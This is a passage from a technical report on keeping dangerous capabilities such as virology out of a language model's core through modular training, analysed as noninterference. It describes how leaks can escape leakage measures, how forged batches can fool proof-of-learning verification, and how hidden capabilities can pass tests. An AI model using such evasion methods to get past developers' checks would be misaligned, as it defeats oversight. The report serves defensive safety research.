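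The choice of g matters for confinement. Suppose some restricted papers contain a random 64-bit catalogue number for a sample and also identify which of 16 growth media makes a virus multiply. One core leaks the catalogue number and another leaks the medium. Under both mutual information and min-entropy, the first leak is 64 bits and the second is 4. If g is 1 for naming the right medium and 0 otherwise, the first leak is 0 bits and the second is still 4, which is the ranking a biosecurity expert would want. The earlier criterion for confining a capability is similar, but it uses attacks in place of guesses and task scores in place of g.

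Nobody has computed any of these numbers for a language model's core, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Computing them requires a probability for every possible set of restricted papers, but a developer has only one set. It also requires the distribution of millions of parameters under each set.

With a public seed, the number of bits leaked may not be informative. The core is then a fixed function of the restricted data, and small differences in the data usually leave some trace in the parameters. In the two-parameter network from earlier, the core ended at 0.5 − 0.25r, where r was the restricted target. If r is equally likely to be any of 16 values, the core leaks all 4 bits of r, even though the core gets worse at the restricted task as r rises.

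The amount leaked also depends on what the observer sees. Ngo and Huisman describe a program that displays the first bit of a three-bit secret, then replaces it with the other two bits. Its final output leaks two bits, but anyone watching throughout learns all three. Developers who publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, similarly let the public see earlier states of the model. A measurement on the final core would miss anything that only an earlier checkpoint revealed.

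### What an average loss can hide

Average loss has the same weakness as mutual information. A loss of −log p is also the length of the shortest code for a token to which the model gave probability p, so an average loss is an average number of bits, and it can hide a rare but complete leak. Suppose a million tokens of restricted text include 200 that spell out a dangerous protocol. A reference model has a loss of 6 on each of the 200, and a leaky core has memorised them and has a loss of almost 0. The average loss over the million tokens differs by

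200 × 6 / 1,000,000 = 0.0012

which is probably less than the difference between two random seeds.

Shilov and colleagues checked token by token whether a few very large losses had raised SGTM's average loss on biology. They plotted the distribution of losses on held-out biology articles for the ablated SGTM model, the two filtered models and an ordinary model. Ablation had raised the loss moderately on many tokens and had not produced a long tail of extreme losses. This is good evidence that SGTM removed biology knowledge broadly.

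This is weaker evidence against a rare leak, because a memorised protocol would add only a few tokens to the low end of the distribution, where every model already has many easy ones such as "of" and "the". Finding the leak would require comparing the ablated model with the reference model on each token of the restricted training text, then reading the passages that the ablated model predicts much better. An average isn't enough, because the models can differ in opposite directions on different tokens, as they did on ordinary and routed words in Cloud and colleagues' forest stories.

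### Differential privacy for a whole domain

Differential privacy limits rare leaks as well as average ones. A training method is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one training example changes the probability of any set of outcomes by a factor of at most e^ε. Developers usually achieve this by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise.

Tiwari and colleagues propose a version for access control, called ε-noninterference. If two datasets agree on all the domains a user may read, then for every query and every set O of possible answers,

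e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[answer in O given D] / Pr[answer in O given D′] ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0, this is ordinary noninterference. With ε = 0.1, forbidden data can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. The all-or-nothing program fails for every finite ε because it publishes, with probability 1, some secrets that it would otherwise never publish.

This would be an attractive definition of approximate confinement if it applied to the core parameters instead of single answers. An attack on the core would then succeed at most e^ε times as often as it would if the restricted texts had been blank. If the best attack scored 0.31 on the reference model, ε = 0.1 would keep its score on the core below about 0.343. A limit on single answers is weaker because leakage adds up over repeated queries. If the model samples its answers independently, the guarantee for n answers together is only nε.

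Standard differential privacy protects one example at a time, but a capability comes from thousands, and the guarantee weakens as the group grows. If D and D′ differ in k examples, changing each one can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so the guarantee for the whole group is a factor of e^(kε). Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit domains contained between 3,000 and 900,000 samples. At ε = 8, which they call moderate, the guarantee for the smallest domain is a factor of e^24,000, a number with more than 10,000 digits. Reducing that domain's total ε to 1 would require an ε of 1/3,000 per sample. They cite accuracy losses of 1% to 40% for GPT-2 even at ε = 8, and the extra noise would make these losses much worse.

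The factor e^(kε) is an upper limit, and the true leak may be far smaller. Still, protecting single examples does not protect a whole domain, because differential privacy lets a model learn what many examples have in common while hiding what is peculiar to one of them. A skill such as virology is mostly what many virology papers have in common. Privacy for single papers could stop a core from memorising one laboratory's unpublished result, but would not stop it from learning the field.

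A guarantee strong enough to cover the field limits what the core gains from the restricted papers on every task, including harmless ones, so the core can learn hardly any ordinary biology from them. A developer who accepts that limit can train the core before using the restricted data, which gives ε = 0 without any noise.

### Counting leaked tokens

The measures that researchers use on confined networks start from performance instead of probabilities. Shilov and colleagues define the leakage of an SGTM run as

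leakage = N_equivalent / N_unlabelled

N_unlabelled is the amount of restricted text that reached the model without a label. N_equivalent is the amount of restricted text that an ordinary model, trained on the same general text, would need to match the ablated model's loss on restricted text. In the experiment with English as the general text and Spanish as the restricted text, N_equivalent was found by training ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, recording each model's loss on Spanish, and interpolating.

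In the run with a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, those 144 million tokens had the effect of 965,000 in ordinary training, so the leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7%. For their 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 as the unlabelled share of the Spanish rose to 40%. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed.

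Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A relatively larger module can't explain the trend, because the module kept the same number of neurons and heads and its share of each MLP layer shrank from 1/8 to 1/32. Longer training might explain it, since the largest model trained for 33,120 steps and the smallest for 3,989, giving the larger models' modules far more labelled Spanish to specialise on. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more data, and all four models are tiny by current standards.

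The total leakage can also rise while the ratio falls. If the ratio halves while the unlabelled text grows eightfold, the core ends up with four times as many tokens' worth of the capability. An attacker benefits from the total, so N_equivalent deserves at least as much attention as the ratio.

A small share of the tokens can also account for a large share of the learning, because a model learns the most from the first tokens of a new language. Suppose the loss on Spanish falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in Spanish text, starting from 1,000 tokens. Going from 1,000 to 144 million tokens takes about 5.2 tenfold increases, and going from 1,000 to 965,000 takes about 3. A leakage of 0.7% would then correspond to 58% of the possible improvement in loss. The real curve will differ, but a low leakage ratio alone cannot rule out a large improvement.

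A more basic limitation for noninterference is that the formula is undefined when labels are perfect, because it divides by the amount of unlabelled restricted text, which is then 0. If the core's loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 20,000 tokens of Spanish, the formula would give 20,000 / 0. This matters because, with perfect labels, restricted text could affect a fully masked core only through an implicit flow.

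The same problem distorts the measure when N_unlabelled is small. Suppose implicit flows always contribute the equivalent of 20,000 tokens. They add only 0.002 to the leakage if there are 10 million unlabelled tokens. If there are 20,000, they add 1, the same as filtering's score, even if the core learned nothing from the unlabelled text. In the bilingual experiment, the numerator also includes whatever the shared embeddings learned from labelled Spanish, which is an explicit flow. The formula counts all of this as leakage caused by missing labels.

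Dividing by the total amount of restricted text would avoid the zero. The restricted text was 718 million tokens of Spanish, so the worked example would score about 0.13%. Reporting N_equivalent alone would be simpler still.

Neither change would reveal a leak that makes the core worse at the restricted task, like the one in the two-parameter network. If the ablated model's loss on Spanish is higher than that of a model trained without any Spanish, no positive amount of Spanish training data would match that loss, so the natural score is 0 even though the core depends on the Spanish text. That score may be right for a developer who cares only about the capability, but it is not evidence of noninterference.

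### Counting compute

To calculate GRAM's compute ratios, Roland and colleagues record an ordinary model's loss on a dataset as training proceeds and fit a smooth curve L(s), where s is the number of steps. The inverse curve L⁻¹ gives the step at which the ordinary model reached a particular loss. For a model with loss ℓ, the compute ratio is

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ_ordinary)

where ℓ_ordinary is the ordinary model's final loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and had reached the loss ℓ after 6,100, the ratio is 0.61. The conversion makes datasets comparable, since a difference of 0.1 in loss may be trivial on one and hard to achieve on another.

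The right baseline for the ratio on deleted topics is the filtered model's score, not the 0 that Roland and colleagues describe as ideal. On stories about deadlines, the filtered model scores 0.65, and GRAM's 0.61 is no higher than that. To score 0 on these stories, a model would have to predict them about as badly as an untrained network does. It would have to be bad at English, or have learned to predict these stories in particular badly, which would itself show that the stories had influenced it.

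A rescaled score, suggested here, makes the comparison explicit. If r is the ablated model's ratio and f the filtered model's, then

excess = (r − f) / (1 − f)

is 0 for a model that matches filtering and 1 for one that matches the ordinary model. On the children's stories, f averaged 0.78 over deleted topics. When every restricted batch updated the core (p_as = 1), GRAM's ratio was 0.89, so its excess was 0.5, halfway from the filtered model to the ordinary one. When restricted batches never updated the core directly, the ratio was 0.69 and the excess was about −0.4. Some of that shortfall comes from a weaker core, since GRAM's ratio on general stories was also lower in that setting. A developer should therefore check that the ablated and filtered models are about equally good at general text before interpreting a difference between them.

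The same caution applies to comparing papers. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both express losses as compute, but the first group's curve connects the final losses of four ordinary models of different sizes, while the second group's follows a single model through training. SGTM's 99% shortfall on biology and GRAM's ratios are therefore on different scales. The 99% figure is also an extrapolation, because it means performance equal to that of a model trained with 1% of the compute. Going by the published settings, the smallest of the four models used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest.

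### How many bits it takes to relearn

Token counts and compute ratios describe what a model can do now, so they can't distinguish a core that lacks a capability from one in which it is dormant, like the core with a virus detector connected to nothing. Roland and colleagues test the model again after fine-tuning, which helps, but a single final score doesn't show how much the model had to learn to reach it.

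Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure that amount. Fine-tuning runs through n examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. Before each update, one records the model's loss on the next answer, in bits. Excess description length (EDL) is the sum of these losses minus what the finished model would need for n new examples:

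EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ stands for the parameters just before example i, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. If the losses on four examples are 6, 4, 2 and 2 bits and the final test loss is 2 bits, the EDL is 14 − 4 × 2 = 6 bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same inputs. Only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so that expected answers take few bits and surprising ones take many. After each answer, both update their copies in the same way. The sum in the formula is the length of Alice's whole message. The second term measures how unpredictable the same number of new answers would still be. The difference is the part of the message from which the model learned something general.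 If the answers are random, the model learns nothing general and the EDL is about 0, however long it trains.

The measurement is meant to distinguish eliciting a capability a model already has from teaching it a new one. Elicitation needs few bits for a large improvement, and each additional example contributes less than the one before. Teaching needs many bits, and each example may at first contribute more than the one before, because the model has to learn several components of the skill before any of them is much use. Donoway and colleagues report these patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication, in a different notation. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

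That experiment resembles the worry about confinement, that a core might have learned virology in a form that ordinary prompts don't reach. EDL could be used to test for it by fine-tuning the ablated model and the reference model on the same virology questions, an application proposed here. Suppose that both models start with a loss of 10 bits per answer and end at 2 after 1,000 questions. If the reference model's loss averaged 6 bits along the way, its EDL is

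1,000 × (6 − 2) = 4,000 bits

If the ablated model's loss dropped almost immediately and averaged 2.1 bits, its EDL is only 100. The two models performed the same before and after training, but the ablated one needed far less training to get there, so it probably already had most of the capability.

A low EDL is not a warning by itself, because a model also has a low EDL if it learns nothing or could already answer the questions. The test therefore has to compare models that improve by similar amounts. EDL also depends on the training algorithm, so both models need the same one, and an attacker may find a better one. Learning the format of the answers can add bits early on that are unrelated to virology. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer itself.

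EDL is still an average, so it can miss rare dangers. Donoway and colleagues show that if a model learns a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs, its average loss improves by only πΔ. If one question in 10,000 is about making a virus more transmissible, and the model saves 10 bits on it, the average improves by 0.001 bits. A developer worried about that question should test it separately.

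### Whether bits track danger

These measures count bits, tokens or steps, but danger does not grow steadily with any of them. A 200-word recipe has about 1,200 characters, which take up about 150 bytes if well-compressed English needs roughly one bit per character. Gigabytes of papers on the history of virology might help an attacker less than that recipe.

One possible safeguard is to prove that the core cannot hold much restricted information. Phan shows that a deterministic program can leak at most the logarithm of its number of possible outputs. A core parameter stored in 32 bits has at most 2³² values, so n parameters can leak at most 32n bits. For SGTM's 254-million-parameter model, that is about 8.1 billion bits. The biology articles contained about 137 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257, each token takes at most 15.6 bits, so the articles take at most about 2.1 billion bits.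 The bound is almost four times that, so it does not rule out the core containing every biology article.

The bound doesn't help with small sets of parameters either. The normalisation layers that SGTM leaves open to all text have about 68,000 parameters, which could in principle store 2.2 million bits, or some 1,800 recipes. Donoway and colleagues note that networks rarely approach this theoretical limit, but a developer who relies on that observation is making an empirical claim about training and no longer has a proof.

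A large capacity also does not imply danger. Gradient clipping can leak one scaling factor per update. Over 10,000 updates with 32-bit factors, the bound on the leak is 320,000 bits, more than 250 times the size of the recipe. But the scaling factors contain information only about how difficult the restricted text was at each step.

A single answer can also matter more than its average information suggests. Donoway and colleagues note that one example may rule out all but one of many hypotheses about how to do a task. For instance, if a yes-or-no test checks for one protocol among 1,024 equally likely ones, a "yes" resolves 10 bits of uncertainty. Donoway and colleagues are wrong, though, to suggest that the mutual information between a two-valued answer and the hypothesis can exceed one bit. Mutual information is an average, and a "yes" that informative comes up only once in 1,024 tests.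 But an attacker who happens to get that "yes" still learns the protocol.

Counting gives a useful bound when a channel is narrow and the developer knows exactly what passes through it. Restricted text affected FT-LoRA's base model only through the choice of learning rate and batch size. If its developers had tried 64 combinations, the choice could reveal at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits about that text. More usefully, the released base would be one of 64 models that had never trained on the text, so no attack could score higher on it than on the most vulnerable of the 64. This is safe because the developer could have trained and tested all 64 models without the restricted data. A limit of 6 bits would not be enough by itself, since 6 bits could identify the right growth medium in the earlier example.

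## Proving confinement from the training procedure

A developer who could prove that nothing from the restricted data reached the core would not need to measure leakage. The finished weights alone cannot prove this, because they come from a single training run, and noninterference depends on whether the core would have been different if the restricted data had been different.

A developer's core C could come from a training procedure that produces C whatever the restricted papers contain, or from one that produces C if the papers mention ferrets and a different core otherwise. Only the first procedure satisfies noninterference, but nobody can tell from C which one the developer used. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) proves a general version of this for systems that an analyst can probe from outside but cannot reset. The analyst can never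 be certain that a secret affects the outputs, because a system that ignores its inputs could have produced the same ones. The paper also proves that the analyst can never be certain that a secret has no effect.

### Comparing two runs

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary property, such as never dividing by zero, is a set of acceptable runs, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs. Two runs that each look harmless can together violate noninterference if they start with the same public values and end with different public values.

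For a deterministic program, two runs are always enough to demonstrate a violation. Self-composition uses this fact to turn noninterference into an ordinary property. It joins two copies of the program, gives each copy its own variables, and adds a check at the end:

start with equal public values; run c; run the copy c′; check that leak = leak′

The original program satisfies noninterference if this check can never fail, so tools for proving ordinary properties will work on the combined program. The branching program from earlier, which sets `leak` to 0 if the secret is even and 1 if it is odd, fails the check when one copy has the secret 4 and the other has 7.

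For a network, self-composition means training twice, with the same seed and general data but different restricted data, and comparing the resulting cores. If training is exactly repeatable, any difference between the cores proves interference. If the cores match, that rules out interference only for the two restricted datasets compared. SGTM's vocabulary allows more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ different passages of 1,024 tokens, so nobody can prove that restricted data never affects the core by trying every possibility.

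A match between the delivered core and the core from a run with blank restricted data is still valuable, because the delivered core is then identical to the reference model. But checking for a match requires a second full training run, and the developer could release the core from that run instead.

### The same weights from different data

Research on unlearning gives another reason to examine the training procedure. Researchers usually count a method that adjusts a finished model as successful if it brings the weights close to those from retraining without the unwanted example. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) object that training with the example and training without it can produce the same weights, so a model could meet this definition of unlearning without changing at all.

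A one-weight model, constructed for this report, shows how this can happen. The model predicts its weight, a, and its loss is half the squared error. A batch with targets 1 and 3 gives an average gradient of a − 2, and so does a batch with targets 2 and 2. If the target 3 came from restricted text, it could not be detected from the updated weight, which would be the same for both batches.

Thudi and colleagues prove that near matches become common as batches grow. If single examples' updates have total variance σ², the update from a random batch of b examples has variance σ²/b, and by Chebyshev's inequality

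Pr[update is at least ε from its mean] ≤ σ²/(bε²)

With a large enough b, almost every batch gives almost the same update, and one can stand in for another.

This also undermines the training log as evidence. In proof of learning, the developer records the model's checkpoints, the batches between them and the training settings. A verifier recomputes the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a small distance of the next checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues show that a dishonest developer can keep the checkpoints and replace every batch that contained the unwanted example. They tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the example and kept the one whose update was closest to the original. With large batches, the error was as low as about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm,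 and that a developer also needs evidence that it ran that algorithm.

In practice, such forgeries may be easier to catch than this suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ from each other and found that forged batches often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who allows only errors as large as those honest differences would reject such batches. Suliman and colleagues also conjecture that constructing exact forgeries from valid data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that in linear regression, the data points that exactly reproduce a given nonzero gradient form a set of measure zero. A randomly drawn point would therefore almost never reproduce it, though exact matches can still exist,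 as in the one-weight model.

The proof also assumes that both datasets come from the same distribution, but virology papers and recipes don't. If their average gradients differ, larger batches make random forgeries harder to find, because each batch's gradient tends to be closer to the average for its own dataset. A batch with one virology paper among hundreds of other texts would be much easier to replace.

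Forging matters for confinement mainly because it is itself an implicit flow. If a developer searches the general data for batches that imitate virology gradients, the virology papers determine which general text the core sees. The core then depends on the secret even though every batch in the log is general. As a precaution, the developer can fix the order of the general data before training and publish a cryptographic hash of it, so that they cannot choose batches afterwards.

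### From single steps to a whole run

Operating-system researchers cannot compare every pair of runs either, so they prove facts about single steps. Zhao (2015) reviews this work in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*. Separation kernels are small operating-system components that divide one computer into isolated partitions. Two of the requirements for a kernel from the US Naval Research Laboratory are close to what confinement needs. Under "no-exfiltration", processing in one partition cannot change memory outside it. Under "no-infiltration", if a partition's memory matches in two machine states, it must still match after the same event happens in both.

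An unwinding theorem shows that if every step meets conditions like these, noninterference holds for whole runs. In Rushby's version, an action by a user who is not allowed to influence an observer must leave the observer's view of the state unchanged. If two states look the same to the observer, they must still look the same after the same action is applied to both. The outputs the observer receives must also depend only on its view.

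The following translation to training is this report's own. Let z be the complete state of a training run, κ(z) the core state within it, and F(z, x) the state after a training step on batch x. The two conditions are

restricted steps: κ(F(z, r)) = κ(z)
general steps: if κ(z) = κ(z′), then κ(F(z, g)) = κ(F(z′, g))

for all states z and z′, all restricted batches r and all general batches g. In words, restricted text must not change the core state, and what general text does to the core state must not depend on the module.

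The core state has to include everything that can affect a later core update: the core parameters, the optimizer's running averages for them, the step counter, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generator, the position in the general data, and any gradients waiting in memory. Zhao describes a kernel requirement that a partition's data areas be empty when the machine is not processing data there. The counterpart in training is to clear the stored gradients between steps.

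The proof is by induction. Take two runs with the same seed, general data and sequence of restricted and general steps, but different restricted text. Let z_t and z′_t be their states after t steps.

1. At the start, κ(z₀) = κ(z′₀), because the settings and the seed are the same.
2. Suppose κ(z_t) = κ(z′_t). If the next step is restricted, neither core state changes, so they are still equal. If it is general, both runs train on the same batch, and the general-step condition keeps them equal.
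3. The core states are therefore equal after every step, including the last, and so are the core parameters.

Because this holds for every seed, the probabilities of the possible cores are equal too.

The two-parameter network from earlier, with core a and module b, meets the restricted-step condition because its restricted step changes only b. It fails the general-step condition because, with b on, a general example with target 1 changes a to a − 0.5(a + b − 1), which depends on b. Checking this one step is enough to find the leak, so there is no need to train the network to the end.

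Real training code often advances a shared step counter on restricted batches, which breaks the restricted-step condition as written. A weaker version allows this:

κ(F(z, r)) = A(κ(z))

where A is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on r or on the module. The induction still works, but now only if both runs have the same number of restricted steps in the same places. AdamW's leftover momentum also fits this version, as long as the restricted gradients it receives for the core are exactly zero.

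If one update combines restricted and general text, the two conditions merge into a single requirement that the new core state depend only on the old core state and the general part of the batch.

### Which methods pass

The table applies the conditions to three published methods, assuming the code clips the core's gradients separately and never adds restricted gradients to them by accident.

| Method and setting | Restricted steps | General steps |
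|---|---|---|
| FT-LoRA (frozen base with adapters) | Pass | Pass |
| SGTM, all general text labelled | Fail at the normalisation layers; otherwise pass in the weaker version | Pass, if the module is off during prediction |
| SGTM, main published settings | Fail at the normalisation layers, and at the embeddings in the bilingual model | Fail on 75% or 90% of general text |
| GRAM, p_as = 0 and p_cr = 0 | Pass, at least in the weaker version | Pass |
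| GRAM on children's stories, p_as = 0.3 and p_cr = 0.5 | Fail on 30% of restricted batches | Fail on 50% of general batches |
| GRAM on virology and other real domains, p_as = 0.5 and p_cr = 0.2 | Fail on 50% of restricted batches | Fail on 20% of general batches |

FT-LoRA passes because its base model never changes once the adapters start training.

Masking the gradients of SGTM's normalisation layers on restricted text would fix the failure in those layers. The unlabelled text is harder to handle. It counts as general data in the proof, because its content is the same in both runs, but it trains the core while the module is on. Turning the module off for this text would satisfy the condition but give up absorption.

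Raising GRAM's p_as setting above 0 breaks the restricted-step condition, and raising its p_cr setting above 0 breaks the general-step condition. In the test with half the labels missing, GRAM also breaks the general-step condition on every unlabelled batch, because all the modules are on while the core learns.

The proof's other requirement is that the two runs start with equal core states. Neither FT-LoRA nor GRAM meets it as published, because Roland and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for both methods partly by using restricted text.

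A training procedure that fails a condition may still produce a final core that does not depend on the restricted data, because a later step could erase the difference. An assignment does this in one of the earlier example programs, but ordinary training is unlikely to erase the difference exactly. A failed condition also doesn't show how much capability leaked.

If a training procedure meets both conditions in their strict form, removing the restricted steps from the run would not change the core. The core is therefore the same as if the developer had trained it on the general data alone, as data filtering does. Training the module alongside the core may produce a better module, because the module can adapt as the core develops, but it cannot improve the core. Any method that removes more capability than filtering when labels are missing must break at least one of the conditions.

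### Checking the training code

A developer could automate much of this check by adapting the rules that compilers use for ordinary programs. The scheme suggested here attaches a label to every tensor, which is an array of numbers such as a weight matrix or a batch of activations. Core state and general batches start with the label "public", and modules and restricted batches start with "restricted". The checker then enforces three rules:

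- Any calculation with a restricted input has a restricted result.
- The code may not write a restricted result into the core state.
- The code may not change the core state inside a branch whose condition is restricted.

When GRAM runs a general batch with a module on, the module's output is restricted. The loss and the core's gradient are therefore restricted too, so the checker rejects the update. It also rejects clipping based on the combined length of the core's and module's gradients. The rule on branches rejects code that skips an update when the loss on a mixed batch is not a valid number, and it would also reject a script that keeps whichever checkpoint has the best virology loss.

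Automatic differentiation in existing training software cannot check confinement, because it tracks gradients, not information. For example, the detached copies in GRAM's code block updates to a module, but their outputs can still affect the core's gradients. The checker must therefore keep the restricted label on detached tensors.

The checker would reject some code that looks safe. For example, its rules treat a restricted gradient multiplied by 0 as restricted, even though the result is normally 0. This strictness is useful because 0 times infinity is "not a number" in standard computer arithmetic. If a restricted text made a gradient overflow, a mask that multiplies by 0 would pass the error on to the core. Overwriting the gradient with new zeros avoids this, as does skipping an inactive module instead of multiplying its output by 0.

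Because a skipped assignment can also reveal a secret, the checker has to analyse the code, including branches that a particular run never takes. Such analysis can find bugs that testing misses. According to Zhao's survey, testing found 16 bugs in the seL4 kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C, and formal verification found another 144. Training software is far larger, so a realistic project would verify the code that handles masks and updates and trust the libraries beneath it.

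That trust leaves a gap because, as Suliman and colleagues explain, training software may time several versions of a calculation and use the fastest. The versions can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. If restricted batches affected the timing, they could in principle change the last digits of the core's weights, much as Lampson's service leaked data through changes in speed. This is very unlikely to transfer any virology, but a developer who wants exact equality should choose the version in advance.

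### Linking the code to the delivered weights

Verifying the training code doesn't help if the developer used different code to train the released model, whether by mistake or on purpose. The most direct way to link the verified code to the released model is to run the code again and get the same weights. Abdullah X got an exact match on a single GPU, which shows that this is possible under controlled conditions. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues argue for accepting no error, since floating-point operations are deterministic. Suliman and colleagues agree that an exact match is possible with the original hardware and software, but consider it unrealistic to require one in general because verifiers often won't have that hardware and software.

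A log can reduce the computation needed for checking, since a verifier can recompute a random sample of steps. If a method meets both conditions, the verifier doesn't need permission to read the restricted text (the virology papers), because the core's updates depend only on its starting state and the general data. The verifier can load a logged core state, train it on the next general batches with no module present, and compare the result with the next logged state. This check would not work for GRAM at its published settings, because reproducing the core's updates requires the modules and the restricted text.

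Checking a random sample of logged intervals is a good way to find systematic mistakes. If a faulty mask affects 1% of the intervals, 100 random checks would miss it 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 500 checks less than 1% of the time. Sampling is much worse at finding one deliberate change in a long run. Any tolerance for rounding also allows a leak that stays below the limit at each step, and small leaks in a consistent direction can add up over thousands of steps.

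Cryptography could remove the need to share the data or to trust the developer's log. Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation, in which the developer supplies a proof that a given program ran correctly. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal only that a claim is true, to unlearning, and proposes defences against two published methods of forging batches. For confinement, the proof would need to cover the order of the general data as well as the arithmetic. Otherwise, the developer could still choose batches to imitate the restricted text.

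### Testing for cause and effect

Where proof is impractical, a developer can treat noninterference as a causal claim and test it by experiment. Tschantz and colleagues proved that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when changing the secret inputs, with the public inputs held fixed, has a causal effect on the public outputs. They use Judea Pearl's definition of causation, in which one variable affects another if setting it to different values changes the other's distribution. An analyst can therefore test for interference as in a drug trial, by assigning the secret inputs at random, keeping everything else the same, and calculating how likely the observed difference would be by chance.

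Tschantz and colleagues developed this approach for websites, for example to find out whether information about a visitor affects the advertisements Google displays. They could not restart Google's system or see all its inputs, so they had to compare groups of simulated visitors. Developers who can repeat a training run exactly need to compare just two runs that differ only in their restricted text, because any difference between the cores is an effect of that text.

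If the runs are not repeatable, the developer has to compare groups of models. For example, the developer could randomly assign five small models to train on real virology and five to train on blanks, then compare their cores on a measurement chosen beforehand. There are 252 ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, so chance alone would make all five virology cores score higher than all five others once in 252 times. This is a permutation test, the method Tschantz and colleagues favour. With three models in each group there are only 20 possible divisions, so the same perfect separation would happen by chance 5% of the time. Three runs per method, the usual number in the SGTM and GRAM experiments, are therefore barely enough to detect an effect this way.

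Such experiments can provide evidence of interference but cannot prove there is none, and Tschantz and colleagues leave detecting noninterference to future work. A measurement such as average loss may also miss interference that exists.

Small paired runs are most useful for testing the two step conditions directly. To test restricted steps, the developer saves the core state, trains on one restricted batch and checks that nothing has changed except what the weaker version allows. To test general steps, the developer gives two copies of a model the same core state but different random modules, trains both on the same general batch, and checks whether the new core states match bit for bit. Making one module's weights extremely large would help expose shared clipping and masks that fail on overflow. These tests take minutes and would have caught the ambiguity in SGTM's code about whether the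 module is off during prediction.

The size of the model does not affect whether a line of code reads a module's weights, so a violation in a small run is good evidence of one in a large run that uses the same code. A clean result is weaker evidence, because large runs have extra code to spread the work over many processors, combine gradients from several smaller batches and restart from checkpoints after hardware failures. The developer should include each of these features in the small test, at least once with restricted and general text in the same update.

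Information can also flow through people, outside the code. Tschantz and colleagues point out that Google might pass a visitor's data to an advertiser, whose response then changes what Google displays. An experiment would detect this effect of the whole system even if Google's own software never used the data to choose an advertisement. In training, a researcher who looks at the virology loss and decides to lower the learning rate or stop early plays the advertiser's role. To include that influence, the experiment would need the researcher to make these decisions anew in each run. Alternatively, the developer could require that the decisions use only general data.

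## Testing the finished model

People who download a released model cannot rerun its training, and its developer may be unable to afford a second run. Both can still test the finished core for the capability the developer tried to keep out of it. If they find it, the network has not confined the capability. A core that passes may still fail a better test, so a pass means more when the testers have searched harder.

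### Loss after ablation

The simplest test is to delete the module and measure the loss on restricted text. If the ablated model predicts virology papers much better than the reference model does, it has failed and needs no further testing.

A high loss is harder to interpret because a model can predict virology badly while still containing most of what it learned. If ablation only lowered the score of every virology term by a fixed amount, the loss would jump, but anyone could restore the model's performance by adding that amount back. Shilov and colleagues guard against this case by fitting a correction to their models' output scores, one number per token. Any rise in loss that remains after the correction must come from more than a fixed shift in some tokens' scores. It could still come from suppression that depends on context, which the correction cannot undo.

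The loss on individual tokens doesn't show whether a capability has been cleanly removed either. Roland and colleagues measured how much the loss on each token of a sentence about a herpes virus rose after they removed virology from the model. With GRAM, the loss rose sharply on specialised words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed on ordinary words. The pattern was the same with MaxEnt, a post-hoc unlearning method that trains a finished model to make its predictions on restricted text as uncertain as possible, yet fine-tuning later reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

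The text that the models write also doesn't show whether a topic is absent or only hidden. Given the opening of a children's story in which a boy hears a strange whirring before dawn, an ordinary model continued with a spaceship and a green alien. GRAM without its alien module wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the MaxEnt model wrote about a humming pantry. Neither mentioned aliens, although MaxEnt had mostly hidden the topic and GRAM had kept it out of the core about as well as filtering.

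### Decoders that find nothing

Testers can also look for restricted information in the model's activations instead of its output. Cloud and colleagues did this in their simplest demonstration of gradient routing. An encoder network compressed each image of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers, and a decoder network rebuilt the image from them. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only through the other 16.

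Two more decoders, called "certificates", each learned to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the encoding, without influencing the encoder. If the main decoder could rebuild a digit and a certificate could not, Cloud and colleagues took this to show that the information about that digit was in the other half. The certificate that used the half meant for 5 to 9 had an average error per pixel of 0.08 on those digits and 0.32 on 0 to 4. Its attempts at 0 to 4 all looked nearly alike.

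"Certificate" is a generous name for this. The result shows what one three-layer network failed to learn, and a different decoder might have succeeded. The reason is clearest for a decoder that predicts probabilities. Let Y be the restricted information and Z the activations. No decoder can have an average loss below H(Y | Z), the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer of Z, so

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − the decoder's average loss

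where I(Y; Z) is the mutual information. A decoder with a low loss proves that the activations contain at least a certain number of bits about Y. A decoder that does no better than guessing proves only that the number is at least 0, which is always true.

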